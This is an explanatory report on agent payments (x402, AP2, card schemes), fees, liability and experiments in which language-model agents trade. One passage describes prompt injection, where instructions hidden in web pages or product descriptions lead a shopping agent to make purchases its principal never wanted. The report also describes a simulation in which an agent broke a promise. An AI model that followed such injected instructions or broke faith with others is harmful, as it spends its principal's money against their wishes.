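# AI-native money and an economy that runs mainly for AI systems

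## What would count as an economy run mainly for AI systems

From here on, "machine economy" means an economy in which AI systems make most transactions and most output serves AI systems. Such an economy would have little need of people as workers, customers or decision-makers. The payments industry uses the phrase much more loosely, for any payment between two machines, which makes an economy run mainly for AI systems sound closer than it may be. "AI-native money" means money designed or chosen for AI agents to use.

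The idea of an economy run mainly for AI systems comes from speculative writing about where automation leads, while the idea of AI-native money comes from a start-up's launch announcement. The two are easy to confuse. Software can pay for things without owning any money, and it could own money in an economy whose factories still worked entirely for people. Anyone judging whether the scenario is under way therefore has to identify whether each piece of evidence concerns software making payments, software owning money, or an economy run mainly for AI systems.

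### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and can act on other systems along the way, for example by buying something. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Economists used these terms long before AI, calling an employer a principal and an employee an agent. The standard problem in that relationship is that no contract can specify everything the employer wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply this problem to software. A designer trains a model towards a reward, but the reward, like a contract, leaves things out, so the designer cannot be sure what the trained agent is pursuing. Hadfield and Koh treat the designer as the principal, while most discussions of payments give that role to the customer who sends the agent shopping. The designer's mistakes affect that customer too.

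Banco de España's *What is money?* defines money as something that serves at the same time as a means of payment, which sellers accept; a unit of account, in which they set prices; and a store of value, which people can save and spend later. An instrument can serve one of these functions without the others. For example, an AI agent might pay with a token whose price is fixed in dollars, from a balance that its principal tops up every morning. The token would then serve as a means of payment and very little else.

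A payment rail, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), moves money between parties. Settlement is the step at which a payment becomes final, which happens after a card reader shows "approved". A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A dollar stablecoin therefore adds a new payment rail but keeps the dollar as the unit of account.

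### Where the idea comes from

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest early picture of an economy without people. His *Book Review* (2016) discussed *The Age of Em*, in which Robin Hanson imagines an economy staffed by "ems", software copies of human brains. Alexander thought further development in the same direction would lead to something worse, which he called the ascended economy. He credited the idea to the philosopher Nick Land but warned that he might be misreading him. After readers objected, Alexander expanded on the idea in a second essay, *Ascended Economy?*.

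Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, the people involved all have human purposes: the inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and the final customer is a mother who wants to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each replacement makes financial sense. Next, an algorithm-run venture fund takes over as owner, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials instead of into family cars. If the same thing happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies that sell to other algorithm-run companies. This economy would show all the usual signs of growth, but Alexander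 called it "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless."

Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, disputing both that such an economy would be pointless and that pressure would make it so. He wrote that minds absorbed in their work can still lead valuable lives, and that much of what looks like waste in a worker is useful, because people who take breaks get more done and a wandering mind finds problems that a focused one misses. The argument about value depends on what kind of minds would do the work, while whom the output would serve is a separate question of fact.

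On that question Alexander is his own best critic. The first companies had to sell to people, he reasons in the second essay, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so every chain of demand should end in a human being however long it grows. Ownership should work the same way, with people as "stockholders of last resort" (he adds, in brackets, a request to be told whether this is right). He could see a few ways out:

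- A loop could form by accident. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the pair trade for ever whether or not anybody else wants either product.
- Purposes could drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a person, and each is slightly out of line with what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something no person has any use for. Alexander's real-world candidate was a proposal to build floating platforms midway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the delay in signals between the two markets.
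- Somebody could set up a machine with money and a purpose of its own, such as an automated charity that pays for mathematical research. It would count in the economy for exactly as much as its share of the money.

Alexander ended by saying that he did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before an economy could develop around it. He did not claim to have settled the hard economic question of whether real production could ever form a closed loop like the one with the steel and the robots.

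In the original review, Alexander wrote that the economy needs people only as labourers, investors and consumers, and that most consumers are already companies, governments and other organisations. This is plausible as a remark about buyers, but it deserves more suspicion than it got. The scenario depends on final use, meaning the use at the end of a chain of purchases that was the reason for all the earlier ones. A bakery buys flour, for example, but the final use is someone eating the bread. The number of companies among the buyers is therefore almost no guide to final use.

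The phrase "AI-native money" has a more commercial origin. In May 2025 the start-up Catena Labs announced $18 million in funding and a plan for a bank built around AI agents. Its co-founder Sean Neville had also co-founded Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. Catena Labs' *Building the First AI-Native Financial Institution* uses the phrase to mean regulated stablecoins. The company prefers them because they settle almost at once anywhere in the world, cost little to send, and let software attach conditions to them, though none of these features makes the money belong to an AI system.

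Weiss (2025), in *Circle cofounder raises $18 million to build 'AI-native bank'*, quotes Neville predicting that no person or business would execute a financial transaction directly: "There will only be agents, only AIs in the future." His company's launch post describes the same agents as acting "in service of human goals". The two statements are compatible because the forecast is about who carries out the transaction. It would come true in full if everybody had an assistant that did the shopping.

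A third source is the academic paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. It describes a "new economic layer" in which agents deal with one another at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. The paper focuses on how far to separate such markets from the rest of the economy. It also concedes that if nobody separates them, the new layer amounts in practice to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy.

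### Four questions to ask of any transaction

Most of the muddle clears up if one asks four things about a purchase and keeps the answers apart.

1. Who chose it? Somebody, or something, settled on this item from this seller at this price.
2. Who receives the payment? Usually a company does, so the answer takes a further step, to the people who draw wages or profits from it.
3. Who owns the money? Holding a balance and being able to spend it is not the same as owning it.
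4. Whose use does it finally serve? An input bought along the way takes its answer from the end of the chain.

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a market in its San Francisco office that is a good test case. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Agents then posted listings and haggled on the employees' behalf without going back to anyone for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents were clearly the ones making the choices, since one employee ended up with exactly the snowboard he already owned.

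The answer to the other three questions is still people. The company gave each employee a $100 budget. Afterwards, each employee received a gift card for $100, plus the value of what their agent had sold and minus the value of what it had bought, and took the goods home. This was a friendly market among volunteers at an AI company, so it doesn't show how common such trade is. It does show that machines can do all the choosing while everything else about a sale stays the same.

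The closest example of a purchase that served an AI system was a joke. An employee told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in the office on Claude's behalf. It is unclear whether Claude has any use for them, but a person thought of the gift, her budget covered it, and a colleague got the money.

An example from Tomašev and colleagues goes further, because no person handles the payment. Two assistants try to book the same holiday lodging for their users. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency meant for agents, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. The assistants make the choices and exchange the money, but the benefits go to their users. One user gets the room, and the other gets a better chance at something they want later. The assistant that was paid holds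 the currency on its user's behalf, as a lawyer holds a client's funds.

The marketing is most likely to mislead about that difference between holding and owning. Catena's May 2026 announcement, *Our Banking and Governance Platform for AI Agents is Open*, says agents can open accounts, hold dollars, and send and receive payments. It also says the humans and businesses behind the agents can set policy, approve activity, cap spending, restrict whom the agent deals with, audit every movement and halt it. An agent with such an account is in much the same position as an employee carrying a company card.

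The bank itself is also an ordinary legal entity. Catena Labs' *Charter Application and Confidential Treatment Request for Catena Trust Bank, National Association* (2026) proposes a trust company that would hold currency, securities and stablecoins for its customers. Catena Labs would be its only shareholder, and the applicants expect all five directors to be US citizens. The federal regulator of national banks conditionally approved the plan on 18 September 2026, according to Lucy's *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust bank charters* (2026).

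Some researchers want a real change in ownership. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that have identities independent of any human operator, own assets and enter binding agreements for themselves. AI systems would then own money, and they might also become final users, as in Alexander's mathematics charity, because an owner with money and preferences is a customer. However, the paper is a proposal and describes no such agents at work. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), despite its nearly identical title, concerns a much milder change. It defines its subject by who performs, prepares and checks economic action, so an economy could fit the definition even if people earned all the income, owned all the money and consumed everything it made.

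### Ten agents and one buyer

Suppose ten AI agents work in a chain. The first gathers some data and sells it to the second for 10 cents. Each later agent adds 10 cents' worth of work and charges 10 cents more than it paid, until the tenth sells a finished report to a person for $1.00.

Turnover, the total value of all the sales, is 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 cents, or $5.50. Nine of the ten sales are between machines, and they total $4.50, or 82% of turnover. Machines therefore trade mostly with machines, but the chain has produced only one thing, a report worth a dollar, and a person has it. That person's dollar is also the only money that came in from outside. The tenth agent keeps 10 cents of it and owes 90 to the ninth, which keeps 10 and owes 80 to the eighth, and so on down the chain. The $4.50 of machine trade comes from counting what remains of that same dollar again at each step.

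The 82% depends on how finely somebody has sliced the work. With *n* agents that each add the same value, the share of turnover between machines is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which climbs towards 100% as *n* grows. The report need not change at all:

| How the $1.00 report gets made and sold | Turnover | Share between machines | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI-run firm does every step and sells to a person | $1.00 | 0% | A person |
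| Ten agents add 10 cents each; the last sells to a person | $5.50 | 82% | A person |
| A hundred agents add 1 cent each; the last sells to a person | $50.50 | 98% | A person |
| Ten agents; the person's own assistant does the buying | $5.50 | 100% | A person |
| Ten agents; the buyer is an AI system with its own money and purposes | $5.50 | 100% | An AI system |

The payments in the bottom two rows are the same size and run between the same kinds of party, so a ledger of the sales would look identical. The difference is that a person reads the report in one case, while no person ever wanted it in the other. Even if machines made every transaction, that alone would not show that the economy runs mainly for AI systems.

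A low share would not rule the scenario out either. If Alexander's steel company and his robot company merged, the trade between them would disappear from the sales figures because transfers within a firm are not sales, but the robots would still be mining for steel to build more robots.

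## How an AI agent pays for something

In the chain of ten agents, the second agent paid the first agent 10 cents for some data. That payment would be hard to make through an ordinary online shop. A person would have to open an account, type in a card number and press a button, and the card fees alone would probably come to more than 10 cents.

Two protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) handle different parts of an agent's purchase. x402 lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets a seller and a payment company check that a person allowed a purchase. An agent can use the two together, showing that it has permission through AP2 and paying through x402.

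### One cent for some market data

Every reply from a web server carries a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402 means "Payment Required". It lay dormant until Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, built x402 around it in May 2025. The sample payment in *x402 Specification v2* is for access to market data, at a price of 10,000 units of the stablecoin USDC. A unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the data costs 1 cent. In the order that Coinbase's *How x402 works* gives, the purchase runs like this:

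1. The agent requests the data, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server sends back code 402 instead of the data. The reply states the price, the token, the blockchain, the seller's address and a time limit of 60 seconds. A seller can list several ways to pay, and the agent picks one.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that holds its signing key, signs an authorisation to transfer 1 cent. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
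4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side for the seller. The facilitator checks the signature, the buyer's balance, the amount, the dates and the match with the seller's terms, then simulates the transfer to make sure it would go through. No money has moved yet.
5. The server does the work, in this case preparing the data.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and the program that runs USDC moves 1 cent from the buyer's address to the seller's. This is settlement. Coinbase's *FAQ* puts it at about one second.
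7. The server delivers the data with a confirmation of the payment.

The authorisation in step 3 follows *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), a standard proposed well before anybody was building payment systems for AI agents. The x402 documents call it EIP-3009. The signed message contains the payer, the payee, the amount, its start and expiry times, and a random number that works only once. On most blockchains a payer also has to submit the transaction and pay the network's fee, often in a separate cryptocurrency. Under this standard somebody else can do both, so the agent needs to hold only USDC.

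The random number helps software that buys many things at once, because the payments can reach the blockchain in any order. If the numbers were consecutive, the fifth payment would fail whenever it arrived before the fourth. Each number works only once, because the USDC program records it as used and rejects a second attempt.

A facilitator never holds the funds, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402. It also cannot change the payee or the amount, because the signature fixes both. It can still refuse a payment, and Coinbase's facilitator screens payments against sanctions lists and declines those involving high-risk addresses. Anyone can run a facilitator, but *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of them accounted for 71% of activity in mid-May.

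x402 is neither money nor a payment rail. As Circle explains, it sets out how buyer and seller negotiate, while the chosen payment method determines how funds move. The specification even leaves room for bank transfers and ordinary currencies. In practice nearly everyone uses stablecoins: on the family of blockchains compatible with Ethereum, USDC made up 98.8% of the dollar volume that Ling and colleagues counted.

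The protocol does not record whether the buyer was an AI agent, since a person using an app can pay in exactly the same way. The specification also puts the buyer's budget management out of scope, so any spending limit has to come from the wallet or from whoever built the agent.

### A pair of boots under a mandate

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy hiking boots in her size as soon as a shop has them for $150 or less. The shop needs to know whether she agreed to the purchase, but an x402 signature shows only that somebody's wallet signed.

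AP2 handles this with mandates, which are recorded, checkable permissions that state what an agent may buy and how much it may spend. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the shop and covers the goods, while the Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the money.

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase made while the buyer is away. The agent first drafts "open" mandates, which set limits without naming a particular order. A screen that no language model may control shows the buyer those limits. Before leaving, the buyer confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs the mandates with the buyer's key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the job.

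Later the agent finds boots for $140 and fills a cart. The shop signs a record of the cart and the price. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that one order, ties them to the shop's record and signs them with its own key. The company that holds the woman's payment details checks the order against her limits and, if it is within them, issues a payment token. The agent passes the token to the shop, which also checks the order against her limits before starting the payment. The shop's payment processor checks again, and the agent gets signed receipts for the order and the payment.

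A shop may use a language model to talk to the agent, but AP2 requires all of this checking to happen in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Its designers treat the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. That is sensible, but the process has a weak point at the start, because the same agent drafts the mandates from its interpretation of what the woman wants. If it has misunderstood her, she has to notice on the confirmation screen. "Boots, size 39, up to $150" is easy to check, but people will probably approve a page of conditions without reading it closely.

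A person who stays to the end sees the final cart and signs for that instead. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary web checkout can often do the same job in that case. The protocol is therefore most useful when the person is absent. Google added this mode in the version covered by *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026).

### The competing schemes

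Several other schemes cover some of the same ground. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in April, describes the main ones from card and technology companies.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) runs "Instant Checkout", which OpenAI built with the payment company Stripe to let people buy things inside a ChatGPT conversation. It uses ordinary card processing and in early 2026 carried a 4% fee on sales that an agent completed. Visa and Mastercard focus on identifying the agent. They register it and give it signatures and card tokens so that a shop can tell a legitimate shopping agent from a malicious bot. The payment then goes over the existing card network.

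Stripe also has a scheme with Tempo Labs, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which is closer to x402. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, groups the two together because in both the server answers a request with its payment terms and the agent pays when it sends the request again.

| Scheme | Main backers | What it does | Latest known position |
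|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Coinbase; now the x402 Foundation | Puts a payment inside a web request | In use since May 2025; foundation running since July 2026 |
| AP2 | Google; now the FIDO Alliance | Proves that a person allowed a purchase | Version 0.2; optional in Google's shopping standard since August 2026 or earlier |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Completes a purchase inside a chat | In use in ChatGPT in early 2026 |
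| MPP | Stripe and Tempo Labs | Puts a payment inside a web request | Far less traffic than x402 in May 2026 |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa | Identifies agents on the card network | In pilots in April 2026 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay and Agent Suite | Mastercard | Identifies agents on the card network | Agent Suite dated to the second quarter of 2026; a machine-payment version named in July |

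The companies behind these schemes overlap a good deal. The x402 Foundation's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Google, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, and Mastercard and Visa representatives chair the alliance's payments group. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to work alongside AP2. The payment companies clearly want a say in whichever standard wins, but joining a foundation takes little commitment and is weak evidence of how much a company uses the standard.

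In the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Google's standard for connecting shops to agents, AP2 mandates apply only when the shop and the shopping platform both support them (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*).

### What a small payment costs

Card networks work well enough for buying the boots but badly for buying the market data, because a card fee usually has a fixed part, however small the payment. Each payment also needs its own authorisation, with checks for fraud, sanctions and the card issuer's rules, whether for $140 or 1 cent. Zhang and colleagues make this point about Mastercard Agent Pay, which they consider a poor fit for agents that make frequent small payments.

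The card figures below assume a fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common price for small online sellers in the United States. For blockchain payments, Coinbase gives each seller 1,000 free settlements a month through its facilitator, then charges 0.1 cent each. The blockchain figures are minimums because they exclude the separate network fee.

| Size of payment | Card fee | Coinbase fee, settled singly | Coinbase fee, 1,000 payments in a batch |
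|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 32.9 cents (33%) | 0.1 cent (0.1%) | 0.0002 cents (0.0002%) |
| 1 cent | 30.03 cents (30 times the payment) | 0.1 cent (10%) | 0.0002 cents (0.02%) |
| 0.1 cent | 30.003 cents (300 times the payment) | 0.1 cent (100%) | 0.0002 cents (0.2%) |

The exact card fee hardly affects the result. A seller who negotiated the fixed part down from 30 cents to 5 would still lose money on every 1-cent sale. Such small sums are not unusual on x402. OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) reports 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million over thirty days, an average of about 32 cents. The card fee above would take 31 of those 32 cents.

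Blockchain payments also work poorly for the amount in the bottom row. On a payment of a tenth of a cent, Coinbase's fee takes the whole amount, before any network fee. A stablecoin makes 1-cent sales workable, but it does not by itself make the smallest sales workable.

Batching is the usual response. The buyer deposits money in a payment channel, which lets the two sides keep a running account off the blockchain. The agent signs a voucher for each purchase, the facilitator checks it for free, and the seller later claims the vouchers together. The last column of the table assumes one deposit and one claim for 1,000 payments, so two charges of 0.1 cent cover them all. Coinbase says a single transaction can handle thousands of payments.

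The saving depends on repeat purchases from the same seller. An agent that buys only one 0.1-cent answer from a seller saves nothing, because the deposit costs as much as the answer. Money also stays in the channel until somebody spends or withdraws it.

Card payments can also be batched, which weakens the usual case for putting small payments on a blockchain. If a company buys $10 of prepaid credit from a data seller by card, the fee is 59 cents, or 5.9%. That credit covers 10,000 purchases at 0.1 cent each, which the seller can track in its own records. This is far cheaper than settling each purchase separately in USDC, though more expensive than a large USDC batch. However, someone has to open an account and tie up money with each seller in advance. The price advantage of x402 is therefore greatest for an agent that buys a little from many sellers it hasn't used before.

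Some purchases have no fixed price because the cost depends on how much computing the job takes. x402 handles these with a scheme called "upto", in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Ling and colleagues proved a limit of this scheme when the seller runs a reasoning model, which does much of its work out of sight before it answers. If the seller charges only for the visible answer, no price can both be fair to honest customers and bound the seller's losses when dishonest customers provoke a lot of hidden work.

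### Three layers, two of them rule-based

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. The first is intent and orchestration, where the agent works out what the person wants, searches, compares and negotiates. The second is authorisation and control, where software decides whether the payment may go ahead. The third is settlement. In the boots example, searching belongs to the first layer, checking the purchase against the woman's limits to the second, and transferring the $140 to the third.

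They want to confine language models to the first layer. A language model picks its words by sampling from probabilities, so the same instruction can produce different results, and sometimes a mistake stated with confidence. That is tolerable in a search for boots, where a poor suggestion does little harm, but a mistake in settlement may be impossible to undo.

Operators can make a model more predictable by adjusting its settings, but Davidovic and Tourpe do not think that is enough. An investigator has to be able to reproduce a payment decision exactly, and the decision has to be legally interpretable. A rule such as "reject anything over $150" meets both requirements. People still exercise judgement, but beforehand, when they write the rules.

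Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle and do not claim that every payment system follows it. Existing payment systems already blur the boundary. Banks and card companies have used machine learning to score fraud risk since the 1990s, and the note describes a Visa tool that scores a payment in milliseconds and then automatically approves, declines or flags it. They reply that such models inform the rules but do not authorise anything themselves. That distinction is weak if the rule only compares the model's score with a threshold.

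A basic x402 payment also fits the model awkwardly. AP2 supplies a complete second layer, while x402 supplies a signature check and leaves spending limits to others, so the limits on what the language model can spend depend on the wallet. An agent with an unrestricted key and $500 in its wallet can spend all $500, and every payment will pass the facilitator's checks.

Rules also cover only what somebody thought to write down. The woman's mandate will stop her agent from paying $180, but the agent could still buy boots she would hate if they meet every condition.

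### Where a person can still step in

The principal can best control the agent's spending before it starts, by setting the budget, the permitted sellers and the expiry date. During the purchase, a rule can require a person to approve large or unusual payments. Under AP2, a shop or a payment company can also return an error when it cannot tell whether an order meets the limits, and the user then has to approve the final cart.

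Once the agent has signed an authorisation, very little time is left to cancel it. The standard behind x402's authorisations has an optional function for cancelling unused ones, but in the sample payment the authorisation lasts 65 seconds and settlement takes about one second. A person could not realistically read an alert, understand it and cancel in time, though software could if somebody had set it up to watch for particular patterns.

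Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-value or high-risk payments, along with "kill switches" that can halt an agent. They also warn against relying too heavily on either. Waiting for approval delays payments that others may be counting on, people cannot keep up when many things go wrong at once, and an attacker could trigger a badly designed switch.

Having a person review each one-cent payment makes no economic sense, because a minute of their time costs more than the purchase. But an agent stuck in a loop that makes ten 1-cent payments a second would spend $360 an hour, and only a cap on total spending would stop it, because no single payment would be large enough to trigger an approval rule.

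### Refunds, disputes and liability

Card customers can ask their bank to reverse a payment when the goods never arrive, but x402 has no equivalent. Coinbase's documentation describes standard x402 payments as irreversible, so a refund is a new payment that the seller chooses to make. It mentions escrow, which holds money until a condition is met, as a possible addition in a future specification. Hardly anyone will care about refunds for a cent's worth of data, but the same rule would apply to a $140 pair of boots bought through x402.

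The protocol does not check the goods either. The facilitator confirms that the payment is valid, but nobody in the seven steps confirms that the market data is accurate or even present. A buyer can therefore have a complete record of paying for data that is worthless or missing.

Sellers also face risks, because checking a payment and settling it are separate steps, and the seller often does the work between them. Ling and colleagues found several kinds of flaw that result from this separation or from careless handling of authorisations. Some let a buyer use one payment for the wrong item or for more than one delivery, and others mean that a payment never settles after the seller has done the work. In the worst cases, tests on official software and a live service showed that a dishonest buyer could take everything without paying properly. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies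 concerned and proposed fixes, several of which software makers or sellers can adopt without changing x402 itself.

The buyer's main weakness is the agent. Somebody can hide instructions in a web page or product description, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its principal. Zhang and colleagues describe the wider problem as misuse under valid authorisation, where the key is real and the amount is within the limit, but the principal never wanted the purchase. Better signatures do not prevent this, although tight limits on sellers and amounts reduce the damage.

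AP2 helps more with disputes than x402 does, mainly because it preserves evidence. Together, the mandates and receipts show what the woman approved, what the shop offered and what the agent signed. If the agent paid $180 when her limit was $150, they show that the companies responsible for checking the limit let the payment through. They give her little help if the agent bought ugly boots within the limit, because they show that everyone did their job. AP2 doesn't cover how disputes are resolved, so the shop's returns policy, the card network's rules or a court would have to settle them.

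Existing law gives those bodies limited help. Most payment rules are written for payments that can each be traced to an instruction from the account holder, but under a mandate she approved a set of conditions and never saw the order. Davidovic and Tourpe say that current rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from a customer's own negligence when an agent makes something up and sends money to the wrong place. A bank might have to refund the payment if it treats it as unauthorised, but might not if it blames the customer for trusting the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) says that the legal principal "remains human or institutional", so the agent cannot take the loss itself. It is still unsettled whether the customer, the shop, the payment company or the firm that built the agent has to pay.

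## Whether AI agents need money of their own

The agents that bought market data and hiking boots were spending somebody else's money, in dollars or in a token that its issuer promises to redeem for dollars. Some people think AI agents will need money of their own. They may mean that agents need money at all, that they need a new form of it, such as stablecoins, or that they need a new unit of account to replace the dollar. Agents that trade with many strangers have good reason to use money. The case for a new form is weaker, because an agent acting for a person or company mostly needs permission to spend from an existing account. Very little supports the case for a new unit of account.

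### Trading without money

Suppose twelve traders each hold a different good, and each wants one of the other eleven, picked at random. When a trader finds the holder of the good it wants, there is only a 1 in 11 chance that the holder wants the trader's good in return. Economists call this kind of mutual match a double coincidence of wants. Money removes the need for one, because a trader can sell to one party and buy from another.

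Software might be able to do without this workaround. An agent could message every other trader in seconds and find a chain of swaps that no person would have the patience to arrange. Imas and Krishnan tested the idea with language models, in an experiment they described on Imas's blog. Each agent starts with its own good and has to obtain a different one. It takes one action per round, and succeeds if it gets the good it was after. They tried four arrangements:

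- **Barter.** The agents negotiated in pairs. This worked in the smallest markets, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate was below 50%.
- **A central planner.** A hub with a view of the whole market coordinated the trades, which made things only slightly better.
- **IOUs.** Agents could give one another promises to pay later. A few more trades got going, but the market still didn't work well or scale up.
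- **An exchange with money.** Agents posted bids and offers in a common currency. Every agent succeeded, and the work grew only in proportion to their number. With eight agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

In conversation, the models described turning IOUs into money as the smart thing to do, but oddly, no IOU ever began to circulate as money. Imas and Krishnan conclude that markets for agents will need institutions designed from above, such as identity systems, settlement and clearing houses.

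The setting is too simple to support all of that. The fourth arrangement introduced money, a central exchange and fixed prices together, and no other arrangement had money without an exchange, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the money. Imas and Krishnan point out that their exchange ran without problems, whereas real ones run short of cash and serve traders with unequal computing resources.

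The planner's poor score is stronger evidence of the models' weakness than of a flaw in planning itself. If every agent got the good it wanted on the exchange, then some allocation satisfied everyone. If the agents wanted the same goods in both arrangements, a short conventional program could have found that allocation by looking up who held what. Kidney exchange programmes already use software in roughly this way to find swaps among donors and patients without money. A small group whose wants are all known can therefore manage without money if somebody does the matching competently.

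Larger markets are harder to run without money, largely regardless of how clever the traders are. *Money as Minimal Complexity* (2015) treats a market as a network in which the goods are points and the direct swaps on offer are links. Traders must be able to turn any good into any other, through several swaps if necessary. The paper applies four natural conditions and some measures of complexity to a large class of such networks. With enough goods, the only network left is a star, in which one central good, money, trades directly against each of the others.

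With 12 goods, trading every other good against a single one takes 11 markets, while a separate market for every pair takes 66. With 1,000 goods, the figures are 999 and 499,500. Faster traders can cope with more markets, but somebody still has to run them and keep their prices consistent.

### A perfect record in place of money

*The Technological Role of Fiat Money* contains a better argument for doing without money. Fiat money has no use of its own, and nobody promises to exchange it for gold or anything else. The article argues that its only technological role is to be a society's memory. Somebody with $20 can show that they have supplied something to somebody, without anyone having to look up what it was. The article takes three standard economic models of money and replaces the money with a full record of all past transactions that everyone can see. The outcome people reached with money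 is still possible as an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by being the only one to behave differently.

Nobody could keep such a record for a whole human society, but it is more realistic for software with a shared ledger. In the chain of ten agents, the first could hand over its data for free after checking that the second had always done useful work for others. It would then rely on the record to get help when it needed it.

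However, the result shows only that the outcome is possible, and it assumes that everyone's full history is public. An agent that takes without giving must be unable to return under a new name, but software can easily create new names. The traders also have to agree on what a given history entitles an agent to. If they do this by reducing each history to a single score, which rises when an agent supplies something and falls when it takes something, that score is a form of money.

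### Whether agents would invent money

Much simpler programs than language models have done so. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds a 1990 study by Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent. It has 150 traders of three types, and no type can make the good it consumes:

| Type | Makes | Consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 2 | Good 1 |
| 2 | Good 3 | Good 2 |
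| 3 | Good 1 | Good 3 |

No two types of trader can each supply what the other consumes. The traders meet in random pairs, hold one item at a time and pay to store it, with good 1 by far the cheapest to store. Each type has a list of if-then rules and a running score of how well each rule has worked. All scores start at zero, so the traders initially have no basis for choosing one rule over another.

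Within 1,000 periods, good 1 had become money. Type 2 traders, who never consume it, had learned to accept it and trade it for good 2. They held good 1 about 53% of the time, close to the 50% that theory predicts. In the original study, the traders also learned to accept a worthless token.

The difference from the IOU experiment probably comes from repetition. Accepting a good you can't use helps you only if someone later takes it in trade, and the simple traders had a thousand periods to learn this. A language model can explain money well and still have no reason to expect that the agent next to it will accept an IOU. But when a higher reward for consumption meant that type 1 simple traders should have accepted the most costly good in order to pass it on, they never learned to.

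In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave language-model agents a balance they needed to keep running and let them decide how to use it. Each simulated world had six identical agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when its balance reached zero. In most worlds, agents could earn more by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, with answers confirmed by an automatic checker. Agents could also talk, vote and transfer energy, but nobody told them to trade.

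In the world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and made eight collective choices about resources, but they transferred nothing to one another. They still had energy left when the world ended, so a lack of energy doesn't explain the absence of transfers. But this was only one world, and the agents had little to trade because they had no work to do.

In the main comparison's 12 worlds with puzzles, agents made 86 transfers, although two worlds had none. The transfers totaled about 135 units, against 944 earned from puzzles, and averaged roughly half a day's upkeep. Many look more like aid than trade. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have covered their next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. But agents also made 18 loans, in which the borrower sent energy back within a day.

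In half of these 12 worlds, the agents elected an agent to hand out the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the system assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the winner control over the work increased inequality among the agents by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, but work also went unassigned on fewer days. Three times, an agent traded its vote for a puzzle and received the puzzle. Another winning candidate gave a promised puzzle to a different agent and later admitted breaking its promise.

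None of this tests whether agents would invent money, because Zhang and Shang supplied it in the form of energy. Agents could store and spend energy, and they needed it to stay alive. Four further worlds come closer to such a test. In them, energy was only a number on the screen, which agents could still transfer but no longer needed. Agents could have used it as a currency, for example to pay for access to puzzles, but they made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Instead, they made 36 promises of access to puzzles and traded votes for access five times.

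The breakdown by model doesn't support the conclusion that the agents replaced payments with politics. Of the 40 transfers that disappeared, 39 came from the GPT worlds, while the whole increase in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. The agents also had little use for a currency, since there were only six of them and one thing worth buying. Still, as with the IOUs, a transferable token with no use of its own didn't become money among language models. If agents do use money, it will probably be money that people have set up for them.

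### Stablecoins and the tests of sound money

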